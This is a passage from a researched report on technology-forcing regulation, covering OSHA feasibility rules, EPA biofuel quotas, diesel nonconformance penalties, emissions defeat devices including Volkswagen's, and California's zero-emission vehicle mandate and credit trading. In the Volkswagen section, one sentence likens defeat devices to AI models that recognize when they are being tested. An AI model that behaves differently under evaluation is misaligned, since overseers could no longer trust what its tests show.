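The Office of Technology Assessment judged that OSHA had been right about technical feasibility in seven of the eight cases and about economic feasibility in six, with the lead rule unclear on both. The cases included many of OSHA's most controversial rules and were not a random sample. They also provide little evidence about whether officials can foresee inventions, because OSHA usually based its forecasts on conventional controls such as better ventilation, and firms often found something cheaper.

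OSHA has made little use of the freedom the courts gave it. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, finds that the agency treats controls as feasible when they are commonly known, readily available and already in use somewhere in the industry. In 2006, for instance, it limited hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, to 5 micrograms per cubic metre. It had proposed 1 microgram, but decided that too many workplaces could not meet that limit without respirators. It expected the weaker limit to leave between 10 and 45 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed throughout their careers. The note attributes OSHA's caution partly to the need for evidence, most of which comes from existing plants. An agency may therefore be legally free to look beyond current practice but lack the evidence to defend a stricter standard in court.

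One of the eight rules shows that regulation can encourage research on measurement. In 1984 OSHA limited ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment, to 1 part per million. Government health researchers had recommended 0.1, but instruments could not measure levels that low reliably enough. By 1986 or 1987 the researchers and others had demonstrated methods that could. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks that concern over OSHA's rule prompted better instruments, and that OSHA might have justified a stricter limit if it had looked ahead. But people could already check the limit OSHA set, so hospitals did not have to prove that they met one nobody could measure.

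### When the regulated firms cannot make the product

A 2007 energy law required oil refiners to use growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from woody or fibrous plant material. Unlike carmakers and chemical companies, which could work on the problems regulators gave them, refiners depended on producers to make the fuel. Congress set a target of 500 million gallons for 2012 but told EPA to lower it to the volume it projected producers would make. EPA projected 8.65 million gallons. It had also projected millions of gallons for both 2010 and 2011, but producers made none that qualified in either year. Refiners had to buy credits from the government to cover the shortfall.

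EPA acknowledged that it wanted its projection to encourage the new industry. In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2012 requirement because the law required a neutral forecast that aimed at accuracy. Judge Stephen Williams described EPA's approach as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He contrasted it with earlier technology-forcing rules, which put pressure on the firms that could innovate.

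Carmakers also depended on outside suppliers for their catalysts, so the obligation doesn't have to fall on the inventor. But they chose the suppliers, designed the engines and ran the tests, so they could do a great deal to make the whole system work. The refiners of 2012 were only customers, and a larger quota raised their costs without giving them a better way to produce the fuel.

### Predictions after Chevron

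In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the 1984 doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Most of the feasibility cases predate Chevron, but some of their reasoning is still vulnerable. In the diesel case, Mikva accepted EPA's reading of an obscure condition for relaxing the nitrogen oxide limit because it was reasonable, although he said other readings were possible. A judge today would have to choose the best reading.

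The 2024 decision that ended Chevron deference left room for courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy, such as whether a filter will be ready in five years. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of a railway, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on detailed factual judgments. But agencies still have to explain their decisions. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before Chevron deference ended, the Court temporarily blocked an EPA smog plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

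The three-part showing therefore probably still applies where Congress has clearly authorized an agency to require technology that does not yet exist. An agency that has to infer this power from vague wording is in a weaker position than before 2024. The table shows who must prove what under each test.

| Dispute | What the agency must show | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay of the 1975 car limits | That its forecasting method is reliable, if it uses a forecast to outweigh actual tests | That the technology is not available, on the balance of the evidence |
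| Diesel soot limit set five years ahead | Answers to theoretical objections, the major steps left, and plausible reasons why industry can finish each in time | A flaw in the theory or in the agency's reasons; a general warning of trouble is not enough |
| Workplace limit, when OSHA adopts it | A reasonable possibility that the typical firm can comply in most operations, at a cost the industry can survive; no comparison of costs and benefits | That OSHA lacks substantial evidence for its findings |
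| Workplace limit, when OSHA enforces it | That the company missed the limit | That the limit has proved infeasible, for one operation or for the whole industry |
| Cellulosic biofuel quota | A neutral forecast of what producers will make | That the agency tilted its forecast to promote the industry |

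## Diesel engines and the pricing of missed standards, 1977 to 2016

Suppose four engine makers meet a new standard on time and a fifth misses it. The regulator could ban the fifth company's engines, but that might close the company and leave buyers short of trucks. It could relax the standard, but the four that had paid to meet it would then face a cheaper competitor. Leventhal described this harm to technological leaders in 1973. Or the regulator could let the fifth company keep selling and charge it for the shortfall. Leventhal mentioned such payments in a footnote, but the law at the time did not provide for them.

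### The penalty Congress added in 1977

In 1977 Congress created a noncompliance penalty, which EPA calls a nonconformance penalty, for heavy vehicles and their engines. Chief Judge Patricia Wald's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Thomas* (1986) quotes the House committee, which did not want EPA to set standards at the level the "laggard" could reach and expected the penalty to keep the laggard in the market. NRDC argued that every standard therefore had to match the best engine in the industry. Wald disagreed and let EPA weigh costs and capabilities across all manufacturers. Even so, EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) says that without the penalty the agency might have had to set standards more cautiously.

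EPA offers the penalty only under three conditions. The standard must be new or have become harder to meet. Meeting it must take substantial work. And at least one manufacturer must be likely to miss it for technological rather than economic reasons. An engine whose emissions exceed an upper limit cannot qualify. That limit is usually the previous standard, so a company can pay to keep selling engines that meet the old standard for a while, but not engines that pollute more.

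By law, the fee must reflect how far the engine misses the standard, rise over time, and "remove any competitive disadvantage" to companies that comply. EPA tries to remove that disadvantage by charging a noncompliant company roughly what it saves by missing the standard.

### Calculating the fee

The formula is in eCFR's *Calculation and payment of penalty*, part of the government's online code of regulations. For an engine fairly close to the standard, the fee in the first year is:

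Fee = F × MC50 × (CL − S)

CL is the engine's emission level and S is the standard. MC50 is the industry's average cost of removing one more unit of pollution. F is a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.3 that raises this average to the cost for the companies with the most expensive compliance.

In 2012 EPA applied the formula to nitrogen oxides from the heaviest diesel engines. The standard was 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour, a unit that measures emissions relative to the work an engine does. MC50 was $10,729 per gram and F was 1.173. The fee for an engine emitting 0.30 grams was therefore 1.173 × $10,729 × 0.10, or $1,259.

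For engines further from the standard, the formula changes at X, the emission level at which the fee equals the average total cost of complying (COC50). Above X it becomes:

Fee = COC50 + (COC90 − COC50) × (CL − X) / (UL − X)

A company pays the maximum fee for an engine at the upper limit (UL). That fee equals COC90, the total cost of compliance at the 90th percentile. In 2012 the upper limit was 0.50 grams and COC90 was $3,775. COC50, the cost for a typical company, was $3,219, so a typical company would have saved over $500 per engine by complying instead of paying the maximum fee.

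Each year EPA raises the fee for inflation, and by more if companies paid it the year before. The agency thought the $3,775 fee could exceed $5,000 by 2015. A company that switches to a complying engine can recover part of the fee's engineering component, from 90 percent in the first year down to 5 percent in the seventh.

The engine maker Caterpillar argued in court that it needed to know the size of the penalty early so that it could compare paying with complying. According to EPA, a federal judge rejected this argument in 2002, saying the penalty was for a manufacturer that had made every effort and failed, not for one that found paying cheaper. But EPA can measure an engine's emissions much more easily than it can judge whether a manufacturer has made every effort.

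### Averaging, banking and trading

In 1985 EPA also let manufacturers average emissions across their engines. If a company sells equal numbers of two similar engines, one emitting 0.10 grams and the other 0.30, together they meet a standard of 0.20. A company that beats the standard earns credits, which it can save for later years (banking) or sell (trading). California later built its electric car program around similar credits.

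NRDC objected that averaging let companies avoid the penalty on their dirtiest engines. Wald upheld averaging, though she admitted that it could make the air worse if it spared companies penalties they would otherwise have paid. Banking rewards early progress, but it has a similar drawback because a company can use its credits to put off a difficult change.

### Navistar and the 2010 standard

In 2001 EPA ordered a 95 percent cut in nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines by 2010. Judge Judith Rogers wrote in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) that no technology existed to achieve it. That was true of trucks, but power plants had used selective catalytic reduction (SCR) since the 1970s. An SCR system sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, where it forms ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and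 water. Engineers had to make this work in a moving truck, and drivers had to refill a second tank with the urea solution.

Most manufacturers chose SCR, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and met the standard, as Judge Janice Rogers Brown recorded in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). Navistar tried to spare its customers the second tank by recirculating more exhaust through the engine, extending a method carmakers had used in the 1970s. It cut emissions to about 0.50 grams and used banked credits to cover the excess over the standard.

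In October 2011 Navistar told EPA that its credits would run out during 2012. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported Navistar's warning that it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks for the American market. EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012), issued on January 31 without first asking for public comment, set an interim fee of $1,919 per engine at the upper limit. Mack, Volvo, Daimler, Detroit Diesel and Cummins sued EPA.

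They won in June. EPA had skipped public comment because it considered the matter urgent, but Brown found that the only emergency was to Navistar's "bottom line". Navistar was still using credits to sell some engines seven months after its warning. Brown also doubted that the fee protected Navistar's competitors, or that a company that had chosen not to adopt a working technology should qualify for it.

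In its final rule that September, EPA replied that if only companies that chose the winning method could use the penalty, everyone would copy the first design that worked. This is a good argument for tolerating Navistar's choice while the standard was being phased in, but a weaker one for 2012, when competitors had been selling SCR trucks for two years.

The final fee was almost twice the interim one. The table shows EPA's estimates of the extra cost of an engine at 0.20 grams compared with one at 0.50.

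| Cost per engine | January 2012 | September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel over the engine's life | $0 | $8,833 |
| Urea solution over the engine's life | $1,374 | −$6,191 |
| Hardware | $474 | $927 |
| Research and development | $9 | $19 |
| Warranty and other manufacturer costs | $62 | $135 |
| Repairs paid for by the operator | $0 | $52 |
| Total | $1,919 | $3,775 |

Much of the increase came from a new forecast that diesel would cost at least a dollar a gallon more than the urea solution. At those prices, a manufacturer allowed to emit 0.50 grams could save money by tuning an SCR engine to burn less fuel and use more urea.

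The research figure is tiny because EPA compared a complying engine with a hypothetical SCR engine tuned to emit 0.50 grams. Measured against an engine that had no SCR and emitted 1.2 grams, the equipment cost was $5,522. EPA chose the hypothetical engine because nobody could legally sell a 1.2 gram engine by then. But the fee hardly reflected what competitors had spent developing SCR, and it went to the government rather than to them. EPA answered that no competitor had shown that Navistar was gaining sales or profits.

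The competitors sued again, and in December 2013 Rogers struck down the final rule as well. EPA had never before offered a penalty after the standard took effect. To justify doing so, the agency had changed its definition of "substantial work" to count work that other companies had already finished, without announcing the change in advance. By then Navistar no longer needed the penalty, so the ruling made no practical difference. The competitors had also challenged four of the certificates that let Navistar sell its engines, but these had expired by the time the D.C. Circuit (2013) ruled.

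Navistar announced in July 2012 that it would switch to SCR, and it bought the equipment from Cummins. Its chief executive left the next month. The company lost about $3 billion that financial year, although much of this was an accounting charge for tax assets. In 2016 it paid $7.5 million to settle federal charges that it had misled investors about the engine's progress. Even on 20,000 engines, the maximum fee in 2012 would have totaled only about $75 million, so the failed technology probably hurt Navistar much more than the fees did.

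The penalty therefore served one of its purposes by keeping a struggling company in business without relaxing the standard for everyone. It did less for the companies that had invested. When they committed to SCR, they could not know that a competitor would later be able to sell engines at 0.50 grams for a fee of $1,919. They won both lawsuits too late to gain much. Setting the fee early would give such companies more certainty. It would also encourage companies to make the calculation that Caterpillar wanted to make, but few should choose to pay if the fee is higher than most companies' compliance costs.

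In July 2026, EPA again proposed nonconformance penalties, this time for engines from the 2027 model year, when stricter nitrogen oxide limits take effect. The same package would weaken warranty and durability requirements. *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later Heavy-Duty Highway* (EPA, 2026) describes a fee intended not to disadvantage manufacturers that are ready for the new limits. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reports that EPA was still reviewing the changes in mid-November, so manufacturers had no final rule weeks before the new model year.

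### The 1998 diesel settlements

A company that cannot meet a standard cheaply can also cheat. In October 1998, seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar and Volvo, settled federal charges that they had put defeat devices in about 1.3 million heavy diesel engines. On the highway, the engines emitted up to three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA estimated the excess emissions in 1998 at 1.3 million tons.

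The cheating depended on the design of the official test. Until the mid-1980s, EPA tested heavy engines at a fixed series of steady speeds and loads. It then introduced a cycle, described by a National Academies committee in the early 1980s, in which speed and load change from second to second. This was closer to city driving, but it included little of the long, steady running that trucks do on highways. Manufacturers programmed the engine's computer to inject fuel earlier once the engine had been running steadily for a while. Earlier injection saves fuel but makes combustion hotter, which produces more nitrogen oxides. EPA discovered this when it examined how the engines behaved outside the official cycle.

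The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend much more on cleaner engines and other projects, for a total of about $1 billion. Most also had to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002, which led to Caterpillar's court dispute over penalties that year. Those limits allowed about 2.5 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides combined. EPA's 2002 penalty rule allowed the heaviest engines to emit up to 6 grams if the manufacturer paid a penalty.

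Since 1985, EPA had let manufacturers pay penalties instead of meeting various heavy engine standards, so these companies cheated in an industry that already had a legal way to miss some standards. A fee does not remove the temptation to cheat if cheating costs less and seems unlikely to be detected.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen used a more elaborate defeat device in its diesel cars, a class of vehicle for which the 1977 law provided no penalty option. The software detected laboratory tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On a test stand, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. EPA said in its September 2015 notice of violation that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The notice covered about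 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean under strict American rules. It hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In September 2015, after California and EPA had refused to approve its 2016 diesels, it admitted that it had cheated on emissions tests. In June 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution.

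Under the 1998 settlements, which required manufacturers to test engines on the road, the university had developed portable equipment for measuring truck exhaust. In this case, a legal duty did help produce a better measure. The gap was fairly narrow, because laboratories could already measure nitrogen oxides accurately and engineers only had to make the instruments work in a moving vehicle.

Both cases suggest that the harder a technology-forcing standard is to meet, the more a company saves by meeting it only during the test. A predictable test makes this easier. AI models that can recognize tests pose a similar problem, even if no developer intends it. Regulators can't keep the whole test secret, because engineers need a known target, and the airbag ruling of 1972 required a test that gave repeatable results. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA kept the official test for approving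 new cars but told manufacturers that it would also check cars under other driving conditions, which it declined to specify.

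## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate from adoption to retreat, 1990 to 2008

In September 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust emissions. Under the zero-emission vehicle mandate, such cars had to make up 2 percent of each company's sales of cars and small trucks in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. At the time, only battery-electric cars could qualify. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), had changed the rule five times by 2008. By the end of 2006 carmakers had put only about 4,400 full-speed battery-electric cars on the state's roads.

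### How a prototype led to a quota

In 1988 ozone in the Los Angeles region exceeded the federal standard on 176 days, and California risked losing federal transport money if it did not make progress. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), which draws on about 50 interviews, reports that many people in government and industry doubted that gasoline cars could become much cleaner. CARB's staff had studied electric cars and decided that they held little promise, because lead-acid batteries cost too much and gave too little range.

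On January 3, 1990, General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype. Roger Smith, the company's chairman, said it could reach 60 miles per hour in 8 seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. He also said that the batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, for $1,500, and that the company was about two-thirds of the way to a marketable car. Many officials and environmentalists later remembered the speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996.

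Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division, already thought the state would eventually need zero-emission cars, partly because the emission controls on gasoline cars deteriorate with age. Test-driving the Impact impressed him and his staff more than the speech did. California law required technology-neutral rules, so they wrote a zero-emission standard and cited the Impact as evidence that a car could meet it.

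The proposal met little resistance because it was a small part of a large package on car emissions and fuels. Oil companies concentrated on fighting a requirement to sell methanol and other alternative fuels. Most carmakers opposed the electric car quota in CARB's workshops, but they worried more about limits on gasoline cars that would take effect sooner. Ford agreed not to oppose the quota openly if CARB allowed enough lead time and phased it in. CARB also promised to review the rule every two years. Senior managers at General Motors expected to negotiate the percentages down later, so regulatory hold-up was a problem from the start.

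The board adopted the package by 8 votes to 0. Andrew Wortman, the one member with an industry background, had moved to drop the sales quota, but nobody seconded the motion.

### The battery that the mandate assumed

Lead-acid batteries in 1990 stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram. Collantes and Sperling give 2,000 watt-hours per kilogram for gasoline, which seems to allow for the energy an engine wastes. A lead-acid battery holding 30 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity carmakers later used, would have weighed about 860 kilograms.

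CARB's staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a similar gasoline car, and at most $3,500 more. They assumed lower maintenance bills would roughly pay for replacement batteries, but Wortman told the hearing that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. The staff had not analyzed costs in detail or studied whether drivers would accept short range and slow charging. They expected the electronics industry, and the mandate itself, to lead to much better batteries.

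In January 1991 the three big American carmakers formed the US Advanced Battery Consortium, which the federal government helped fund. The consortium aimed for a price of $150 per kilowatt-hour and eventually $100, so a 30 kilowatt-hour battery would cost $4,500 and then $3,000. A National Academies committee that reviewed the work said the consortium's goals were meant to fulfill the mandate, but that 1998 "was not a realistic date". It called the long-term performance goals "perhaps even an insurmountable challenge".

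### The 1996 agreements

In 1995 CARB appointed a panel of battery experts to advise it before the first quota took effect. *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Collantes 2005) summarizes the panel's report. Carmakers told the panel that even improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would not give enough range to satisfy 2 percent of customers. Two newer types, nickel-metal hydride and lithium-ion, had done well in laboratories. The panel thought cars with advanced batteries could be available in 2000 or 2001 if companies started pilot production and road tests.

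Battery developers also told the panel that the mandate had been important in attracting investors. If CARB kept the 1998 quota, carmakers would have to sell cars with batteries that most drivers would find inadequate, but if it dropped the quota, the developers might lose the money they needed to produce better ones.

In March 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In exchange, the seven largest carmakers agreed to put about 1,800 cars with advanced batteries on California's roads between 1998 and 2000, and to build more if customers wanted them. They also agreed to sell cleaner gasoline cars in other states, since many of them would eventually end up in California. That December General Motors launched the EV1, the production version of the Impact, at a lease price of about $500 a month. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark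 That Drove Electric Cars* pointed out that the quota no longer existed, though it had helped bring the car to showrooms.

The carmakers supplied the agreed number of cars, but the larger market did not develop. CARB's executive officer told a hearing in 2001 that demand was lacking and that companies were not offering vehicles either. Either could have caused the other, so the demonstration did not show how many people would have bought electric cars if dealers had tried to sell them.

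### What counted as clean in 2001

CARB commissioned a second battery panel in 2000. *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000) is the panel's report. The table compares its findings, as Collantes gives them, with the lead-acid batteries of 1990 and the consortium's goals. The 2000 prices are for batteries produced at the volumes the 2003 quota would require.

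| | Watt-hours per kilogram | Price per kilowatt-hour | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid, 1990 | 35 | about $95 | 15 months, by Wortman's estimate |
| Nickel-metal hydride, 2000 | 65 to 70 | $350 | 10 years |
| Lithium-ion, 2000 | 93 to 138 | $600 | 2 to 4 years |
| Consortium's goals | | $150, later $100 | 5 years, later 10 |

Only nickel-metal hydride batteries were ready for 2003 cars. They gave a range of 75 to 100 miles and would cost $9,500 to $13,000 each, falling only to $7,000 to $9,000 even if more than 100,000 were made a year. CARB's staff estimated that a full-size electric car would cost $13,000 to $24,000 more than a conventional one in the near term. The 1990 rule set a fine of $5,000 for each car by which a company fell short, so a company free to choose between building the cars and paying the fine would have paid the fine.

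In September 2000 the board voted to keep the basic requirement anyway, which surprised even its staff. But it had already begun to count other cars toward the 10 percent. *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999) describes a November 1998 change that gave partial credit to some cars with measurable exhaust emissions. In January 2001 the board went further and let extremely clean gasoline cars supply up to 6 of the 10 percentage points, and hybrids and similar cars up to 2 more. According to Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001), carmakers would have to supply between 4,450 and 15,450 electric cars from 2003, depending on the types they chose.

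Even that many vehicles were expensive for the pollution they avoided. In *Driving Emissions to Zero*, Dixon, Porche and Kulick (2002) found that battery-electric cars cost a great deal per ton of emissions prevented and that this was unlikely to change soon.

### The lawsuit and the switch to fuel cells

General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued to block the mandate in January 2002. CARB had offered credits for hybrids to make the mandate easier to meet. The companies argued that these credits were in effect fuel economy standards, because they depended partly on efficiency, and a 1975 law lets only the federal government set such standards. Courts issued preliminary injunctions that stopped CARB from enforcing the mandate for 2003 and 2004.

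In 2003 CARB removed the references to efficiency and moved the start to 2005. By then carmakers had stopped making battery-electric cars and were more interested in fuel cells, which generate electricity from hydrogen and can be refueled quickly. CARB let them replace the usual percentages with a joint target of 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, 2,500 from 2009 to 2011, 25,000 from 2012 to 2014 and 50,000 from 2015 to 2017. Each company would build a portion based on its market share and could meet much of the rest of its obligation with hybrids.

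These numbers also proved too optimistic. Another expert panel reported in 2007 that fuel cells were still too expensive and not durable enough for production on the scale required after 2011. The staff proposed cutting the requirement for 2012 through 2014 from 25,000 cars to 2,500, but the board settled on 7,500. Automotive Fleet reported that companies would sell nearly 60,000 plug-in hybrids to make up the difference. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2008) puts carmakers' savings from the 2008 changes at about $5.8 billion over six years.

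| Decision | Zero-emission cars required of large carmakers |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 percent of sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001, 10 percent from 2003 |
| 1996 | About 1,800 in total from 1998 to 2000, then 10 percent from 2003 |
| 2001 | 4,450 to 15,450 from 2003 |
| 2003 | 250 in total by 2008, for companies that chose fuel cells |
| 2008 | At least 7,500 in total from 2012 to 2014 |

The original 10 percent quota would have required roughly 100,000 electric cars a year. In 2008 the six largest carmakers were selling about 1.4 million vehicles a year in California, according to the California Air Resources Board's *2008 Proposed Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2008), though that total includes heavier trucks that the 1990 quota did not cover. From 1994 to 2006 carmakers placed 4,400 battery-electric cars and 160 fuel-cell cars in the state, plus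 26,000 small, slow "neighborhood" vehicles.

### Whether the mandate improved the technology

*Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor 2007) concluded that battery-electric cars had not improved in cost or performance. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007), which published the study, said the mandate had done little to make private companies improve either one. It blamed CARB for relying on a single, very advanced technology and then changing the rules so often that companies could not predict demand.

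The 2000 panel's figures support this conclusion on cost, since nickel-metal hydride batteries still cost more than twice the consortium's first goal. The figures support it less on performance, since these batteries stored almost twice as much energy per kilogram as the lead-acid batteries of 1990 and lasted far longer. The mandate probably contributed to these gains, because the consortium paid for research on large batteries to meet it. But manufacturers were already selling small advanced batteries for portable electronics, so the underlying chemistry would have improved somewhat anyway.

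The main evidence on the other side comes from *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000), a University of California, Davis report that CARB commissioned. The report counted American patents containing the phrase "electric vehicle", excluding irrelevant results such as toys. It found 15 to 20 in a typical year from 1980 to 1987 and only six in 1991. The number then rose by about 20 a year until 1998, before falling sharply in 1999. Patents of all kinds grew steadily over the same period, so a general patent boom does not explain the increase.

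Burke and colleagues acknowledge that the timing alone does not prove the mandate was the cause. Once a market for electric cars seemed likely, inventors also had more reason to mention them in patents for parts with several uses, which would inflate the count. But the search also missed some relevant inventions, such as a light magnesium seat frame that General Motors said came from its electric car program. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, cite a separate study in which patents for battery-electric cars leveled off in the late 1990s while those for hybrids and fuel cells kept rising. Companies seem to have moved away from battery-electric cars around the time CARB dropped the early quotas, though disappointing batteries could explain both the companies' shift and CARB's decision.

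Burke and colleagues also report that federal spending on joint electric vehicle research with industry rose from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000, and that research consortia spent about $2 billion. The mandate was an important reason for some of this spending, but the total includes a federal partnership with carmakers that aimed mainly to improve fuel economy. A survey of 134 Californian electric vehicle companies received only 22 replies. About 80 percent of these said the mandate was very or somewhat important to the company's success. From these replies, the researchers estimated that 767 jobs at the 134 companies were directly due to the mandate, but cautioned that the sample was small. Companies that depended on the mandate also had more reason to reply.

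The claim that the mandate led to hybrids is weaker. Burke and colleagues thought companies would probably not have developed hybrids in the 1990s without it. But Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in 1997, before CARB gave hybrids any credit. Vergis and Mehta cite research that found the mandate revived Japanese interest in electric vehicles, while energy concerns, government support and Toyota's own leadership sustained the Prius.

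Hybrids and electric cars could both use better motors, controllers and other power electronics, so work done for the mandate probably helped hybrids somewhat. The American military also wanted high-power electric drives and would have supported some of this work without the mandate. Engineers gained experience too, though nobody seems to have measured how much it was worth later. General Motors learned a good deal about managing new technology from the Impact, but it had started that project before the mandate.

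The mandate's best-supported benefit is cleaner gasoline cars. In 1990, CARB calculated how much pollution power stations would emit to charge an electric car. Carmakers realized that if a gasoline car could be equally clean, the case for requiring electric cars would be much weaker, so the mandate gave them a reason to improve the technology it was supposed to replace. By the end of 2006, they had sold about 672,000 gasoline cars that earned partial credit toward the mandate. Other limits adopted in 1990 also encouraged carmakers to make cleaner gasoline cars, but in 2005 they made 40 percent more of the partial-credit cars than they could use toward the mandate that year.

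### Why batteries were harder than catalytic converters

CARB's staff knew that carmakers had called earlier exhaust limits impossible and then met them. According to Collantes and Sperling, the staff expected electric cars to follow the same pattern as the catalytic converter and did not fully appreciate how the two differed in cost, technical difficulty and appeal to buyers.

By 1973 the catalytic converter mainly needed to be made more durable and mass-produced, whereas in 1990 no battery combined adequate range, a long life and an acceptable price. Researchers had several promising chemistries, but nobody could say which would become cheap enough, or when. Ten years later, the lithium-ion batteries that stored the most energy still wore out within four years. The mandate's measure of success was simple, since anyone could check whether a car had an exhaust pipe, but it gave chemists no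 guidance on how to make a better battery.

Short battery life was also a commercial problem. Eisler points out in *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (2021) that an electric motor would outlast several batteries. Owners would face a large hidden cost, and much of the profit would come from selling replacement batteries rather than cars.

The 1970 law applied to every new car, so buyers could not choose a cheaper, dirtier one. Under the 1990 mandate, gasoline cars stayed on sale beside electric cars that cost more, had a shorter range and took hours to charge. A company could build enough electric cars and still miss its quota if too few people wanted them. It could cut prices until the cars sold, but it would then lose more money on each car as the quota rose.

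## Electric car credits, the mandate's revival and its federal reversal, 2009 to 2026

California's 1990 mandate originally required 10 percent of new cars to be zero-emission by 2003. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together did not exceed 10 percent of the state's sales until 2021. By then CARB had allowed companies that fell short of the quota to buy credits from companies that exceeded it. In 2022 it ordered an end to sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, but in 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission the state needed to enforce that order.

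### How the 2012 credits worked

In 2012 CARB rewrote the mandate for model years 2018 to 2025. *California*, an online guide to the state's rules, lists a requirement of 14 percent for the years up to 2017 and 4.5 percent for 2018. These figures are not directly comparable, because carmakers could meet much of the old requirement with ordinary hybrids and very clean gasoline cars, which CARB stopped counting in 2018. CARB still gave partial credit to plug-in hybrids, which drive some distance on a charged battery before they need their engines. The requirement then rose by 2.5 percentage points a year, to 22 percent in 2025.

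These were percentages of credits, not of cars. A battery-electric car earned:

Credits = 0.01 × R + 0.50, up to a maximum of 4

R is the car's range in miles on a city driving test, which gives a higher figure than the window sticker. InsideEVs' *Unpacking The Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate* gives the example of the 2016 Nissan Leaf, which had a range of 107 miles on the sticker but earned 2.1 credits for its 160 miles on the test. A car that reached 350 miles on the test earned the full 4 credits, whereas the original quota did not reward range. For plug-in hybrids, DieselNet's *USA* gives a similar formula with 0.30 in place of 0.50, so a hybrid with the minimum electric range of 10 miles earned 0.4 credits.

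A company could save surplus credits for later years or sell them, as diesel engine makers already could. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a carmaker delivers 100,000 cars in California in 2020, when the requirement is 9.5 percent. It needs 9,500 credits and has 7,500. It could build more cars like the Leaf, losing $8,000 on each, or buy credits from a competitor for $2,500 each. Suppose also that the fine is $5,000 per missing credit, the amount the 1990 rule set for each missing car.

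| Choice | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build more cars | 2,000 ÷ 2.1 = 953 cars, at $8,000 each | $7.6 million |
| Buy credits | 2,000 × $2,500 | $5.0 million |
| Pay the fine | 2,000 × $5,000 | $10.0 million |

This company should buy credits. If it could cut its loss to less than $5,250 per car, building would be cheaper. The fine also limits the price of credits, since nobody would pay more than $5,000 to avoid a $5,000 fine. A company whose car earns 4 credits collects $10,000 per car from selling them, on top of what the customer pays.

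### What credits did for Tesla

Tesla made only electric cars, so it could sell nearly all its credits. In early 2013 it reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, but it would have reported a loss without the $68 million of zero-emission credits it sold under an earlier version of the system. In 2020, its first profitable year, it reported $1.58 billion from regulatory credits and net income of $721 million. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On*, an opinion article, puts Tesla's credit income since 2017 at more than $10 billion. The 2013 figure covers only zero-emission credits, but the later figures include credits from federal and foreign programs, so California's mandate accounts for only part of them.

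Credits also changed who gained when the big carmakers missed their targets. In the 1990s, the carmakers required to sell electric cars in California were almost the only companies able to build them in quantity, so if they all fell short, CARB had little choice but to relax the rule. The independent firms that broke a similar deadlock over exhaust controls in 1964 had gained nothing by doing so.

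Under the credit system, a newcomer could prove that electric cars were feasible and sell credits to the companies that said they weren't. A carmaker that held out for a weaker rule would fund a competitor while it waited, which made regulatory hold-up more expensive. The newcomer would lose money if the rule were weakened, so it had a strong reason to oppose that. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that the mandate was too weak, according to an InsideEVs headline.

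As in the diesel program, credits also let a company put off a difficult change. If too many are for sale, their price falls and the newcomer earns less from selling them.

### Sales overtake the requirement

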